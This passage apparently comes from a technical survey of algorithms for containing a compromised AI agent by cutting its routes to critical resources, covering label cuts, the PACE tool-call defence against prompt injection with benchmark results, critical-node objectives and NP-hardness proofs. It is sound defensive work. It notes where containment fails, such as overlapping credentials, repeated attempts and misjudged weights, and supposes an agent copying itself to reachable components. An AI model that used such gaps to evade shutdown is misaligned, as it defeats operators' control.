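The limit is even stricter on general graphs. Zhang and Tang cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor bounded by any fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. The problem gets only a little easier if the best cut needs just a few switches, because trying every set of *k* switches takes a number of steps that grows roughly as the number of switches to the power *k*. Zhang and Tang also cite a result that makes it unlikely that any algorithm can avoid an exponent that grows with *k*, even on graphs that are nearly a single line.

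*The Landscape of Minimum Label Cut (Hedge Connectivity) Problem* (2019) lists several cases in which polynomial-time algorithms exist, including *planar* graphs, which can be drawn on paper without crossing edges. But in those cases the task is to split the graph into any two parts, with no particular source or end point. Separating a specific source from a specific end point is hard even on planar graphs, since the routes in Zhan and colleagues' proof form one. A defender who has to separate a particular agent from particular resources therefore cannot rely on these algorithms.

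### When one flow computation is enough again

The problem becomes easy again if the switches at each component are *nested* or *disjoint*. Two switches are nested if one closes everything the other closes, and disjoint if they close nothing in common. Suppose the defender has these switches for the code runner:

```
code runner
└── pause the runner (cost 5)
    ├── revoke its credential (cost 3)
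    │   ├── block database calls (cost 2) → customer database
    │   └── block backup calls (cost 2) → file backup
    └── hold its messages (cost 1) → deployment pipeline
```

Each switch closes everything drawn below it. Pausing the runner closes all three connections, while revoking its credential closes the connections to the database and the backup.

To find the lowest-cost cut, the defender represents each switch in the drawing as one edge whose capacity is the switch's cost. The credential edge can carry at most 3 units and the message edge at most 1, so the maximum flow is 4. The minimum cut revokes the credential and holds the messages, for a total cost of 4. Pausing the runner would cost 5, as would closing the three connections one by one. If holding the messages cost 3, the edge for pausing the runner would limit the flow to 5, and pausing would have the lowest cost.

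The method works because every path to a resource in the network passes through all the switches that could block it. Removing a switch's edge therefore closes exactly the connections that the real switch closes.

Zhan and colleagues prove that this is exact when each switch acts on either the incoming or the outgoing connections of one component, and any two switches on the same side of a component are nested or disjoint. For example, a service might have one switch that refuses all incoming requests and another that refuses only those made with a particular credential. Under these conditions, the network needs at most one node per component and one per switch, and a single flow computation solves it.

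Some switches that stop many components also qualify. Suppose every route into a group of machines passes through a single gateway. Shutting down the whole group then blocks the same routes as closing the gateway, so the defender can treat the two as equivalent. This no longer works if the group has several entrances. Zhan and colleagues note that the problem can then be hard to approximate closely, even though the groups do not overlap.

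The method fails when switches overlap. Suppose one switch closed the connections to the database and the backup, and another closed those to the backup and the pipeline. The backup would have to hang below both switches, but neither switch contains the other, so they can't be drawn this way. Zhan and colleagues give a second proof, by reduction from Set Cover, in which all the switches act on the outgoing connections of a single component. Restricting the switches to one component is therefore not enough if they can overlap.

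In their own system, every running task has its own credential. Pausing a task closes everything that revoking its credential would close, so the condition usually holds. It fails if several tasks share a credential, because revoking that credential then acts at several components. It can also fail if an action needs two credentials, because revoking either one stops the action and the two switches may overlap. The system checks the condition every time and uses a single flow computation only if it holds.

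Issuing separate credentials therefore lets the defender compute the lowest-cost cut quickly and exactly, as well as limiting what a thief can do with any one of them. But revoking separate credentials may take more actions. In the example, the shared credential reduced the cost from 3 to 2.

### What to do about the exceptions

If only a few switches break the condition, the defender can try every combination of these exceptional switches. For each combination, the defender deletes the edges those switches remove, solves the rest with one flow computation, and adds the switches' cost to the result. The lowest total is the exact answer. With *k* exceptional switches, this takes at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> flow computations.

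The example has one exceptional switch, the shared credential, so there are two cases. If the defender does not revoke it, the remaining problem has a minimum cut of 3. If the defender revokes it, at a cost of 1, only the route through the message queue is left, and closing that route costs 1 more. The minimum total cost is therefore 2.

Zhan and colleagues use this method for up to 12 exceptional switches, which takes at most 4,096 flow computations. Each additional exceptional switch doubles that maximum. On their small test workflows, one computation took about 0.03 milliseconds, so all 4,096 would take about an eighth of a second at that speed.

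For more exceptions than that, they use an *integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknown *y*<sub>*a*</sub> is 1 if the defender uses switch *a* and 0 otherwise. Each node *v* also has a number *p*<sub>*v*</sub> between 0 and 1, where 1 marks a node the agent can still reach:

$$\min \sum_{a} c(a)\,y_a \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_s = 1, \;\; p_t = 0, \;\; p_u - p_v \,\le \sum_{a:\,(u,v) \in R(a)} y_a \;\text{ for every edge } (u,v)$$

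The last condition allows the number to fall along an edge only if the defender uses a switch that removes that edge. The number is 1 at the start and 0 at the end, so it has to fall somewhere on every route, which means the defender must cut every route with at least one switch. General-purpose software can solve such programs exactly but may take exponential time.

That software usually begins by letting the unknowns take fractional values, which quickly gives a lower bound on the cost. For grouped switches, this bound can be far too low. Suppose a route consists of 100 connections that all depend on one credential, and revoking it costs 1. In the fractional version, revoking one hundredth of the credential cuts one hundredth of each connection. Over the 100 connections, this adds up to one full cut, so the bound is 0.01 although the true cost is 1.

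Zhang and Tang use an example of this kind to show that the gap can grow in proportion to the number of edges. They also examine a tighter version that counts each label only once per route, but its gap can still grow almost as fast as the cube root of the number of edges. The integer program still gives the right answer, but the software may have to search much longer for it because the bound is so poor.

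Zhan and colleagues' last option is an approximation that needs only one flow computation. The defender weights each edge by the cost of the cheapest switch that removes it, computes an ordinary minimum cut, and then uses the cheapest switch for each edge in the cut. If no switch removes more than *f* edges, the result costs at most *f* times the minimum. This is because each switch in the best possible set removes at most *f* edges, none with a weight above the switch's cost. The edges that set removes therefore have a total weight of at most *f* times the minimum cost, and the ordinary minimum cut cannot have a higher weight.

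In the example, the shared credential removes two edges, one inside the code runner and one inside the ticketing tool, so *f* is 2. Each edge costs 1, and the ordinary minimum cut costs 3. The defender may therefore spend 3 when 2 would have been enough, which is within the guaranteed factor of 2. If a credential controlled 40 connections, the guarantee would weaken to a factor of 40.

*Approximating the Weighted Minimum Label s-t Cut Problem* (2020) describes a method whose guarantee does not depend on how many edges a switch removes. It applies when all switches cost the same. Let *n* be the number of nodes, OPT the number of switches in the best cut, and

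$$L = \frac{n^{2/3}}{\mathrm{OPT}^{1/3}}$$

The method has two stages:

1. As long as some route from source to end point has at most *L* edges, take the shortest one and use every switch that appears on it. No two of these routes have a switch in common, so the best cut needs a different switch for each of them. There are therefore at most OPT such routes, and this stage uses at most OPT × *L* switches.
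2. Compute an ordinary minimum cut on what remains, and use one switch for each edge in it. Every remaining route is now longer than *L*, and only a limited number of long routes fit into a graph of *n* nodes without sharing edges. The cut therefore has at most a constant times OPT × *L* edges.

The two stages together cost at most a constant times *L* times the minimum. Nobody knows OPT in advance, so the method runs once for each possible value and keeps the best result. For 1,000 nodes and a best cut of 8 switches, *L* is 50. Setting each edge's cost to that of its lowest-cost switch therefore gives a better guarantee if each credential controls only a few connections, but the two-stage method may be better if some control hundreds.

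All these methods, including the approximate ones, close every route. However, an approximate method may return a cut that exceeds the defender's budget even when another cut would fit within it.

### The cheapest cut for a single tool call

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum cut on a much smaller scale. Its system steps in just before an agent calls a tool, for example to send an email, and looks for paths along which data could influence a harmful effect of that call. These paths start at untrusted content, such as a web page the agent has read, or at protected data, such as passwords.

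Earlier calls have already happened, so their edges have infinite capacity. The system can cut only the edges of the current call. These lead from each argument, such as the recipient or the text of the email, to the call itself, and from the call to its effect. An argument is *live* if its value can be traced back to one of the sources. Every path to the effect goes through a live argument and then through the call, so a cut has to contain either the edge from the call to its effect or the edges of all live arguments. If *D* is the set of live arguments, the minimum cut costs

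$$\min\Big\{\, c(\text{block the call}),\;\; \sum_{e \in D} c(e) \,\Big\}$$

Suppose the recipient of an email comes from the user, the text from a web page and the attachment from a confidential file. The text and the attachment are live. If blocking the email costs 5, removing the text costs 1 and removing the attachment costs 2, the cheapest cut removes the text and the attachment for a total of 3. Removing only one would leave a path open. A single search of the graph finds the live arguments, so no flow computation is necessary.

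Li and colleagues point out that an optimal cut may not be useful. It improves on blocking the call only if editing the arguments is possible and has a lower cost, which they expect to be rare when a model chose the call. The system may count an edited argument as cut only if the replacement reveals nothing about the original, including its length, and whether the agent makes the call does not depend on the original argument. If a web page led the agent to send an email, deleting the page's text from the email does not undo the page's influence on the decision to send it, so the only remaining cut is to block the call.

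Their tests bear this out. On AgentDyn, a set of simulated tasks and attacks, the system recorded 6,647 calls and proposed a cut for 5,842 of them, but it never once carried out a cut by editing an argument. In a separate comparison on 1,167 test cases from several such sets, Li and colleagues switched parts of the system on and off, using one model, Qwen-3.8-27B. One of the other parts is a permission check, which tests whether the user's request authorises the effects of a call. The results for AgentDyn and for AgentDojo were as follows:

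| Protection | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDojo: useful work | AgentDyn: successful attacks | AgentDyn: useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Cut alone | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Permission check alone | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Cut and permission check | 0.0% | 65.2% | 1.7% | 36.7% |

The cut alone stopped every attack on both sets, but it also stopped most useful work on AgentDojo and all of it on AgentDyn. The permission check alone stopped nearly as many attacks and preserved far more work. Adding the cut to the permission check made almost no difference.

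On eight full test sets, the complete system had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14, while useful work fell by at most three percentage points. However, these results are weak evidence of how well the minimum cut works, because the tested version lets the permission check restore a call that the cut has blocked. Restoring a call that has a live argument reopens a path to the harmful effect, and the call's safety then depends entirely on the permission check.

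## What to minimise when the budget cannot cut every route

If the minimum cut exceeds the budget, the agent will still be able to reach at least one critical resource. The best shutdown then depends on how the defender measures the remaining exposure. In the budgeted reach problem, the measure is the total weight of the critical resources still reachable. Researchers who study epidemics, covert organisations and office networks have used other measures, so a method borrowed from them may solve a different problem from the defender's.

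### Counting critical resources or all components

The budgeted reach problem suits a defender who knows which resources must stay out of reach and roughly how much each one matters. A defender who doesn't know this can count every component the agent can still reach:

$$\lvert \mathrm{Reach}(S,\; G - X) \rvert$$

The firebreak problem counts nodes this way. The count also makes sense if the main worry is that the agent will spread, since any component it can reach might store a copy of it or pass its instructions to other agents.

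The two objectives can lead to different choices. Suppose the ticketing tool in the example also posts to five non-critical chat channels. Disabling the code runner and the message queue leaves seven components reachable, of which only the payment service is critical. Disabling the message queue and the ticketing tool leaves four reachable, but three of them are critical.

### The critical node problem and its variants

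The critical node problem counts connected pairs and has no source. Arulselvan, Commander and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Critical Nodes in Sparse Graphs*, gave it its standard form, and a journal published their work in 2009. They delete at most *k* nodes from an undirected graph. The remaining nodes fall into groups, with a path between any two nodes in the same group and none between groups. A group *C* with |*C*| nodes contains |*C*|(|*C*| − 1)/2 pairs, so the total to minimise is

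$$\sum_{C} \frac{\lvert C \rvert \,(\lvert C \rvert - 1)}{2}$$

Minimising the number of connected pairs favours splitting a network into groups of similar size. In an example from Arulselvan and colleagues, 150 nodes split into three groups of 50 contain 3,675 connected pairs, while the same nodes split into one group of 146 and four single nodes contain 10,585.

*Hybrid Constructive Heuristics for the Critical Node Problem* traces the idea to earlier work by Wollmer and Wood on network interdiction, in which an attacker removes connections instead of nodes. Arulselvan and colleagues also cite a similar problem that Stephen Borgatti studied in 2006. They suggest uses that include choosing whom to vaccinate, breaking up terrorist networks, and taking computers offline to stop a virus. They contrast their objective with that of Matisziw and Murray, who delete connections to separate source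 nodes from destinations. That objective is closer to containment, because it specifies where the threat starts and what it must not reach.

An operator dividing up a network before any incident, without knowing where a fault will start, could reasonably minimise the number of connected pairs. If a fault begins at a random remaining node and spreads through its whole group, the expected number of other nodes it reaches is twice the number of connected pairs divided by the number of remaining nodes. Once operators suspect a particular agent, however, this measure leaves out their most useful information, which is where the fault may have started.

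Later work has produced many variants. *Critical Nodes Identification in Complex Networks* (Chen, Jia et al., 2025) describes three main objectives: minimising the number of connected pairs, minimising the size of the largest group, and maximising the number of groups. Most studies use the first, according to *Memetic search for identifying critical nodes in sparse graphs* (2017). The 2025 survey also covers variants that take account of distances between nodes, give nodes different weights, or treat connections as uncertain. In another, the goal is reversed: to delete as few nodes as possible while keeping every group below a set size.

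The size of the largest group,

$$\max_{C} \lvert C \rvert$$

limits the damage in the worst case, because a fault that starts anywhere can spread to at most that many nodes. The number of groups is a poor guide to containment. In the 150-node example, it favours the split that leaves 146 nodes connected, because that split produces five groups instead of three. The survey also warns that breaking a network into many pieces can disrupt its normal operation, which for an agent deployment means lost work.

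### The build server example

Suppose the company in the example also runs a build server, which turns source code into finished programs using six worker machines. The build server and its workers have no connection to the agent. The defender still has a budget of two shutdowns, but can now choose among the code runner, the message queue, the ticketing tool and the build server.

The first two numerical columns below follow the arrows from the agent. The other three ignore edge directions, as the critical node problem does.

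| Disabled | Critical resources reachable | All components reachable | Connected pairs | Largest group | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code runner and message queue | 1 | 2 | 24 | 7 | 5 |
| Ticketing tool and either code runner or message queue | 3 | 4 | 31 | 7 | 3 |
| Build server and ticketing tool | 3 | 5 | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Build server and either code runner or message queue | 4 | 6 | 21 | 7 | 7 |

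The solution to the critical node problem is to disable the build server and the ticketing tool, which leaves 15 connected pairs. The agent can then still reach the customer database, the file backup and the deployment pipeline. Disabling the code runner and the message queue instead would protect those systems, but it would leave 24 connected pairs, 21 of them among the build server and its workers. Disabling the build server and the ticketing tool also scores better on the size of the largest group and the number of groups. All three measures improve when the defender separates machines that the agent could never reach.

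The classical problem also allows the defender to delete any node. Without the restriction to four components, the best choice would be to delete the build server and the agent, which would leave 11 connected pairs. Deleting them does not help if the agent has already influenced other components.

Accounting for edge directions removes part of the error. In *Critical Nodes in Directed Networks*, Sims and Gilles (2014) call a node a *middleman* if it lies on every path from one particular node to another. In their seven-node example, three nodes are middlemen. If every edge ran both ways, only one of them would be, because the added reverse edges create detours around the other two. A defender who ignores directions can therefore overlook a node whose shutdown would block every real route.

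In the build server example, suppose the build server commands its workers and they cannot act on it or on one another. Suppose also that we count only pairs in which one component can reach the other along the arrows. With six workers, disabling the code runner and the message queue leaves nine pairs, the fewest of any choice. But with eight workers, disabling the build server and either the code runner or the message queue leaves the fewest pairs, even though all four critical resources remain exposed. Only a measure that starts from the agent avoids this problem.

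### Choosing for one objective and judging by another

Operators who already have a list of critical nodes made for another purpose could save time by reusing it. Uğurlu (2026), in *Objective Transfer in Single-Node Network Criticality*, calculates how much they could lose by doing so. He finds the node whose deletion does the most damage by one measure, then compares the damage it does by a second measure with the most that deleting any single node could do by that second measure. The graphs are connected and undirected, and the deleted node counts as lost.

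The guarantees depend on the two measures:

- The best node for connected pairs achieves at least 2 − √2, or about 59%, of the best possible result for the largest group.
- The best node for the largest group achieves at least two thirds of the best possible result for connected pairs.
- No fixed percentage holds when one of the measures is the number of groups.

The first two limits cannot be improved, because Uğurlu constructs graphs that come as close to them as desired.

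One of his examples has nine nodes: a centre connected to two hubs, each with three more nodes attached. Deleting the centre leaves two groups of four, with 12 connected pairs in total. Deleting a hub leaves one group of five and three single nodes, with 10 connected pairs. Deleting the centre therefore minimises the largest group, and deleting a hub minimises connected pairs, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference. If each hub instead had 100 nodes attached, deleting the centre would still create only one additional group, while deleting a hub would create 100.

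Such disagreements are rare in small graphs. Uğurlu checked all 261,080 connected graphs with nine nodes and found only 129 in which no single node is the best one to remove for minimising both the number of connected pairs and the size of the largest group. There are none with fewer than nine nodes. The smallest graph in which all three measures have entirely different best nodes has 11 nodes. These counts give every graph equal weight, so they do not show how often the measures disagree in real deployments.

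The two percentages also hold for any larger number of deletions, provided the set is exactly optimal for the first measure. They are not guaranteed for a set found by an approximate method. The best single deletion may be a poor first choice when two are allowed. In a row of five nodes, deleting the middle one leaves the fewest connected pairs, but the best two deletions are the second and fourth nodes, which leave no pairs connected.

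Uğurlu also considers the case where other nodes may fail by chance. In one six-node graph, the node whose loss does the most damage changes once each of the others has more than about a 76% chance of failing. The value to a defender of shutting down a component can therefore depend on which others are already offline.

None of his guarantees covers what can be reached from a particular source, and an example shows that no similar guarantee is possible. Suppose an agent can reach ten critical resources only through one gateway, a build server with 20 workers sends jobs to the agent, and the defender can disable one component. If edge directions are ignored, disabling the build server leaves 66 connected pairs and disabling the gateway leaves 231. The solution to the critical node problem is therefore to disable the build server, which protects none of the ten resources, whereas disabling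 the gateway would protect them all.

### Making the remaining route longer

A defender who cannot close every route may still be able to slow the agent down until operators can do more. The objective is then to make the shortest remaining route to any critical resource as long as possible:

$$\max_{X} \; \min_{t \in T} \; \mathrm{dist}(S, t;\; G - X)$$

Here *dist* is the length of the shortest path from the source to resource *t* after the shutdowns.

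*Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) uses a version of this objective for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access in Windows networks. It assumes attackers use BloodHound, a program that finds the shortest chain of accounts and computers leading to the most powerful administrator account. The defender blocks connections to make this chain as long as possible on average across the attacker's possible entry points. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) adds that a route with more steps gives the attacker more chances to fail or be detected.

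Counting steps may not distinguish between the options. In the build server example, every choice of two shutdowns leaves a route with two connections, so all the choices tie. The defender can often choose better by setting each connection's length to the time it takes to use. If a refund takes 30 minutes to process and every other route takes one minute, disabling the code runner and the message queue gives operators 30 minutes to respond, while any other choice gives them one minute.

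Lengthening a route delays the agent without closing the route, so it helps only if the defender is ready to use the extra time. A defender who plans no second round of shutdowns should minimise the exposed weight instead.

### Allowing for routes that may fail

The objectives so far treat every remaining route as one the agent can certainly use. In practice, a filter may catch its request, or another agent may ignore its instructions. If each connection works only with some probability, the defender can minimise the expected exposed weight:

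$$\min_{X} \; \sum_{t \in T} w(t) \, \Pr\big[\, t \in \mathrm{Reach}(S,\; \tilde{G} - X) \,\big]$$

Here $\tilde{G}$ is the graph with only the connections that turn out to work.

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of getting through the code runner, a 10% chance of getting through the message queue, and an 80% chance of getting through the ticketing tool. Getting through either of the first two exposes the three resources behind it, while getting through the ticketing tool exposes one. Disabling the code runner and the message queue leaves an expected 0.8 resources exposed. Disabling the ticketing tool and the code runner leaves an expected 0.3, even though three resources remain reachable on the map rather than one.

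This reasoning can fail when an agent can keep trying. With 20 independent attempts, its chance of getting through the message queue rises from 10% to 88%, so the expected number of exposed resources is 2.6. Leaving the ticketing tool running would almost certainly expose the payment service, but that is only one resource, so disabling the code runner and the message queue is again the better choice.

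*Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025) assigns each connection separate probabilities that an attacker's attempt to use it will succeed, fail or be detected. After a failure the attacker can try another connection, but detection ends the attack. The defender blocks up to *k* connections to minimise the attacker's chance of reaching the administrator account. The attacker may try each connection only once, which could make the defence look stronger than it would be against an agent that can repeat its requests.

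*Heuristic algorithms for the stochastic critical node detection problem* (Bayarsaikhan, Arulselvan and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the critical node problem in which each connection exists only with a given probability. This version still has no source node.

An epidemic objective comes closer to containment. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) describes a program that starts from a given outbreak and estimates how many infections removing each node would prevent within a fixed number of steps, including the node's own infection and those it would cause further on. The general methods for breaking up networks in the same software library do not calculate this. The program counts all infections equally, so the defender of an agent deployment would still have to add weights.

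### Setting weights and allowing for errors

Every weighted objective requires someone to judge how bad it would be for the agent to reach each resource. Muruaga calculates his damage scores from three ratings between 0 and 1. *Scope* reflects how many people or systems are affected, *irreversibility* how hard the damage is to undo in the time available for recovery, and *sensitivity* how confidential the data is. With his default settings, the score is

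$$d(r) = 0.4 \times \text{scope} + 0.4 \times \text{irreversibility} + 0.2 \times \text{sensitivity}$$

A user's calendar entry, rated 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, scores 0.14, while sending an external email, rated 0.7, 1.0 and 0.5, scores 0.78. The exact scores matter little in Muruaga's proof about delegation, which requires only that they be consistent, but they can determine which components the defender shuts down in the budgeted reach problem.

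Adding scores together also assumes that several minor harms can outweigh a serious one, which the scores may not have been meant to show. Six calendar entries total 0.84, so the formula counts exposing them as worse than letting the agent send external email. A defender who disagrees needs a wider scale, on which serious harms score hundreds of times as much as trivial ones.

A single weight per resource may be too crude if the agent could do several things to that resource. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines a "blast radius" between two actions from the sensitivity of the resources they affect and the resources' positions in the organisation. According to the paper, this does not measure an operation's severity, since two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero even if one reads a record and the other deletes it. The defender can avoid this problem by making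 reading and deleting separate nodes with separate weights.

Some harms are also worse when they occur together. If the agent deletes only the customer database or only its backup, operators still have a copy of the data, but losing both may be irreversible. The defender can represent this by adding a joint node for the loss of both, with its own high weight.

Moderate errors in the weights often don't change which components are best to disable. In the example, disabling the code runner and the message queue is the best choice as long as the payment service weighs less than the customer database, file backup and deployment pipeline combined. If all four have an estimated weight of 1 and the other three estimates are correct, this choice is wrong only if the payment service's true weight is more than 3. Operators can therefore solve the problem with several plausible sets of weights and see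 whether the answer changes before arguing over exact values.

If every estimated weight is within a factor *r* of the true one, a defender who finds the best choice for the estimates leaves at most *r*² times the minimum true weight exposed. The true weight exposed by that choice is at most *r* times its estimated weight. Its estimated weight is no higher than that of the truly best choice, which is at most *r* times the minimum. If every estimate is within a factor of two, the exposed weight is at most four times the minimum.

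This limit fails if a resource has a weight of zero by mistake, for instance because nobody listed it as critical. Zhan and colleagues show the effect of a zero weight in their smart-home service, where they chose to protect the devices but not the assistant's answers to users. After a late alert, their minimum cut stopped every harmful lamp command, but an average of 32.6 answers affected by the corrupted schedule still went out per run, compared with 33 when they did nothing. Their simpler method, which pauses every contaminated task, stopped all of these answers.

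Errors in shutdown costs can matter just as much. Zhan and colleagues estimate these costs with rules of thumb, such as adding 0.5 for each healthy running task that a revocation restricts. Because their system must close every route to a protected action, a wrong cost can waste healthy work but cannot leave a route open. Under a fixed budget, a wrong cost can also leave routes open. If the defender in the example overestimates the cost of disabling the code runner as 1.5, disabling both it and the message queue appears to cost 2.5, which exceeds the budget of 2. The defender would then disable the message queue and the ticketing tool, leaving three critical resources exposed instead of one.

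## Why the budgeted problem is computationally hard

A defender with an accurate map, exact weights and exact costs may still be unable to find the best shutdowns in reasonable time. Cutting every route is computationally easy when each switch stops one component. If the budget is too small to cut every route, the defender must leave some critical resources exposed, and choosing which ones is NP-hard. The problem remains NP-hard even when all components cost the same, all resources count the same, and every route has only one component between the agent and the resource.

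The difficulty here comes from resources that the agent can reach in more than one way. It does not depend on shared switches, which Zhan and colleagues used in their Set Cover proof.

### Turning a clique problem into a containment problem

The proof starts with a problem about undirected graphs. A *clique* is a set of nodes with an edge between every two of them. In 1972, Richard Karp showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a graph contains a clique of *k* nodes. Three steps turn any such graph *H* into a deployment:

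1. For each node of *H*, create a component that the agent reaches directly and that costs 1 to disable.
2. For each edge of *H*, create a critical resource of weight 1, with arrows leading to it from the two components at the ends of that edge.
3. Give the defender a budget of *k*.

The agent can reach each resource through either of two components, so the defender must disable both to protect it. A set of *k* disabled components contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. Disabling a pair protects one resource if *H* has an edge between the two corresponding nodes, and none otherwise. The defender can therefore protect *k*(*k* − 1)/2 resources if and only if *H* contains a clique of *k* nodes.

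Anyone with a fast method for the budgeted reach problem could apply it to this deployment, count the protected resources and compare the total with *k*(*k* − 1)/2. That would quickly show whether *H* contains a clique of *k* nodes. The budgeted reach problem is therefore at least as hard as the clique problem.

A graph with four nodes is enough to see this at work. Nodes A, B and C form a triangle, and one extra edge joins C to D:

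```
A ------- B
 \       /
  \     /
   \   /
     C ------- D
```

In the deployment, the nodes could be four accounts that the agent can use, and the edges four databases that each accept two of the accounts. Database AB accepts accounts A and B, database CD accepts C and D, and so on. With a budget of 3, the defender has four choices:

| Accounts disabled | Databases protected | Number |
|---|---|---|
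| A, B and C | AB, AC and BC | 3 |
| A, C and D | AC and CD | 2 |
| B, C and D | BC and CD | 2 |
| A, B and D | AB | 1 |

Three shutdowns can protect at most three databases, and disabling A, B and C protects that many because they form a clique. With a budget of four, the defender can protect all four databases. Disabling a clique of four nodes would protect six, so the graph contains no four-node clique.

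*Minimizing the Influence of Misinformation via Vertex Blocking* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same construction to study false rumours on social networks. The defender blocks a limited number of accounts so that a rumour reaches as few others as possible. The count includes every account, so disabling *k* components lowers it by *k* plus the number of resources protected. The extra *k* is the same for every choice, so the best choice does not change. Minimising the total number of reachable components is therefore NP-hard too.

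Closing connections instead of disabling components does not make the problem easier. In the deployment built from *H*, closing the agent's connection to an account always protects at least as much as closing that account's connection to one database. *Mitigating Misinformation Spreading in Social Networks Via Edge Blocking* (2023) also proves that choosing which connections to block is NP-hard, even when all of them have weight 1.

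The problem is also hard when each component opens only a few resources. Sorge (2013), in *A More Complicated Hardness Proof for Finding Densest Subgraphs*, proves that finding the *k* nodes with the most edges among them is NP-hard even if no node has more than three edges. In a deployment, this limit means that each component leads to at most three critical resources. The result was known before Sorge's paper. It does not follow from the clique argument, because a graph with at most three edges per node cannot contain a clique of more than four nodes.

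### What a small budget changes

A defender who can afford only a few shutdowns can try every combination. This works for very small budgets, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. For 300 components of equal cost, and a computer that tests a million combinations per second, the times are as follows:

| Shutdowns | Combinations | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 million | 4.5 seconds |
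| 5 | 19.6 billion | 5.4 hours |
| 10 | 1.4 billion billion | 44,000 years |

With *n* components and a budget of *k*, the number of combinations grows roughly as *n*<sup>*k*</sup>, so the budget appears in the exponent. It would be much better to have an algorithm whose running time is at most

$$f(k) \cdot n^{c}$$

where *c* is a fixed number and *f* can be any function of the budget, even one that grows very fast. A problem with such an algorithm is *fixed-parameter tractable*. If the running time were 2<sup>*k*</sup> × *n*, for example, ten shutdowns among 300 components would take about 307,000 steps, which is less than a second's work.

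Some problems are unlikely to have a fixed-parameter algorithm. A problem is *W[1]-hard* if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in a class called W[1]. Most researchers believe that some problems in W[1] have no such algorithm. Finding a clique of *k* nodes is the standard example of a W[1]-hard problem.

The construction above turns a search for a clique of ten nodes into a containment problem with a budget of ten. A fixed-parameter algorithm for the budgeted reach problem would therefore also be one for finding cliques, so the problem is W[1]-hard with the budget as the parameter. Any method that always finds the best choice is likely to slow down sharply as the budget grows, even if the budget remains a small fraction of the deployment.

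The problem may remain hard even if the defender accepts an approximate answer. With a budget of 10, a defender could disable five separate pairs of components, with each pair protecting one resource, and so protect five resources. The best choice might protect 45, nine times as many. *Computing Densest k-Subgraph with Structural Parameters* (2022) cites a proof by Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm that no fixed-parameter algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor that grows more slowly than the budget. The proof assumes that large cliques hidden in random graphs are very hard to detect, which nobody has proved.

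### Protecting many resources or leaving few exposed

In the deployment built from *H*, the number of protected resources equals the number of edges among the *k* chosen nodes. Choosing the *k* nodes with the most edges among them is the *densest k-subgraph problem*. A method that guaranteed some fraction of the best protection in every deployment would guarantee the same fraction for this problem. Approximating the best protection is therefore at least as hard as approximating the densest *k*-subgraph.

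The best known polynomial-time guarantee for the densest *k*-subgraph comes from *Detecting High Log-Densities* (2010). On a graph with *n* nodes, its method finds at least the maximum number of edges divided by roughly *n*<sup>1/4</sup>, improving on an earlier factor slightly below *n*<sup>1/3</sup>. For 10,000 nodes, *n*<sup>1/4</sup> is 10, so the method might find 100 edges where 1,000 are possible. *Computing Densest k-Subgraph with Structural Parameters* still gave this as the best known guarantee in 2022.

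Nobody knows how much better a fast method could do. *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi, 2026) reports that nobody has proved it NP-hard to come within even a factor of 1.001 of the maximum. The known limits rest on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that solving 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem in logic, takes exponential time. Under this hypothesis, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any constant factor. *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (2016) shows that, under the same hypothesis, no such method can guarantee even a factor that grows almost as fast as a power of *n*.

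Xie and colleagues also conclude from their construction that no polynomial-time method can come arbitrarily close to the best answer unless P = NP. But their argument relies on a result about the densest *k*-subgraph that Subhash Khot proved under the stronger assumption that some problems in NP take more than 2<sup>*n*<sup>ε</sup></sup> steps, for some ε above zero, even with randomised algorithms.

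All these results measure success by how many resources the defender protects, whereas the budgeted reach problem minimises the weight that stays exposed. Protected and exposed weight always add up to the same total, so the same shutdowns are best by both measures, but an approximation can be good by one and bad by the other. Suppose there are 1,000 critical resources and the best shutdowns protect ten of them. Doing nothing protects none, yet it leaves only 1% more exposed than the minimum, 1,000 compared with 990. If the best shutdowns instead protect 990, a choice that protects 900 achieves 91% of the maximum but leaves 100 exposed, ten times the minimum.

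The difference is large in the deployment built from *H*. If the defender disables the *k* components that lead to the most resources, the number of resources exposed is at most twice the minimum. The proof uses the sum of the number of resources behind each component still running. This sum counts every exposed resource once or twice, so it is at least the number exposed and at most twice that number. Disabling the components with the most resources makes the sum as small as possible, so it is no larger than the sum for the choice that exposes the fewest resources, which is at most twice the minimum.

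Laekhanukit and colleagues call this version *Minimum k-Vertex Cover*, where their *k* is the number of components left running. They cite proofs that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor below 2 if the unproven Small Set Expansion Hypothesis holds. On the same deployments, a simple rule gives a factor of 2 for exposed resources, while the best known factor for protected resources is about *n*<sup>1/4</sup>.

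The factor of 2 depends on each resource having only two components in front of it. *Minimizing the Union* (Chlamtáč, Dinitz and Makarychev, 2016) studies a problem that allows any number. The task is to choose a fixed number of sets from a collection so that together they contain as few different items as possible. In a deployment, each set would be the resources behind one component, and the chosen sets would be the components left running.

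One method comes within a factor of about *n*<sup>1/4</sup> of the minimum, where *n* is the number of components. This improves on the factor of 2√*n* in *The Densest k-Subhypergraph Problem* (2016). A substantially better factor is impossible if a conjecture about detecting dense patterns in random structures holds.

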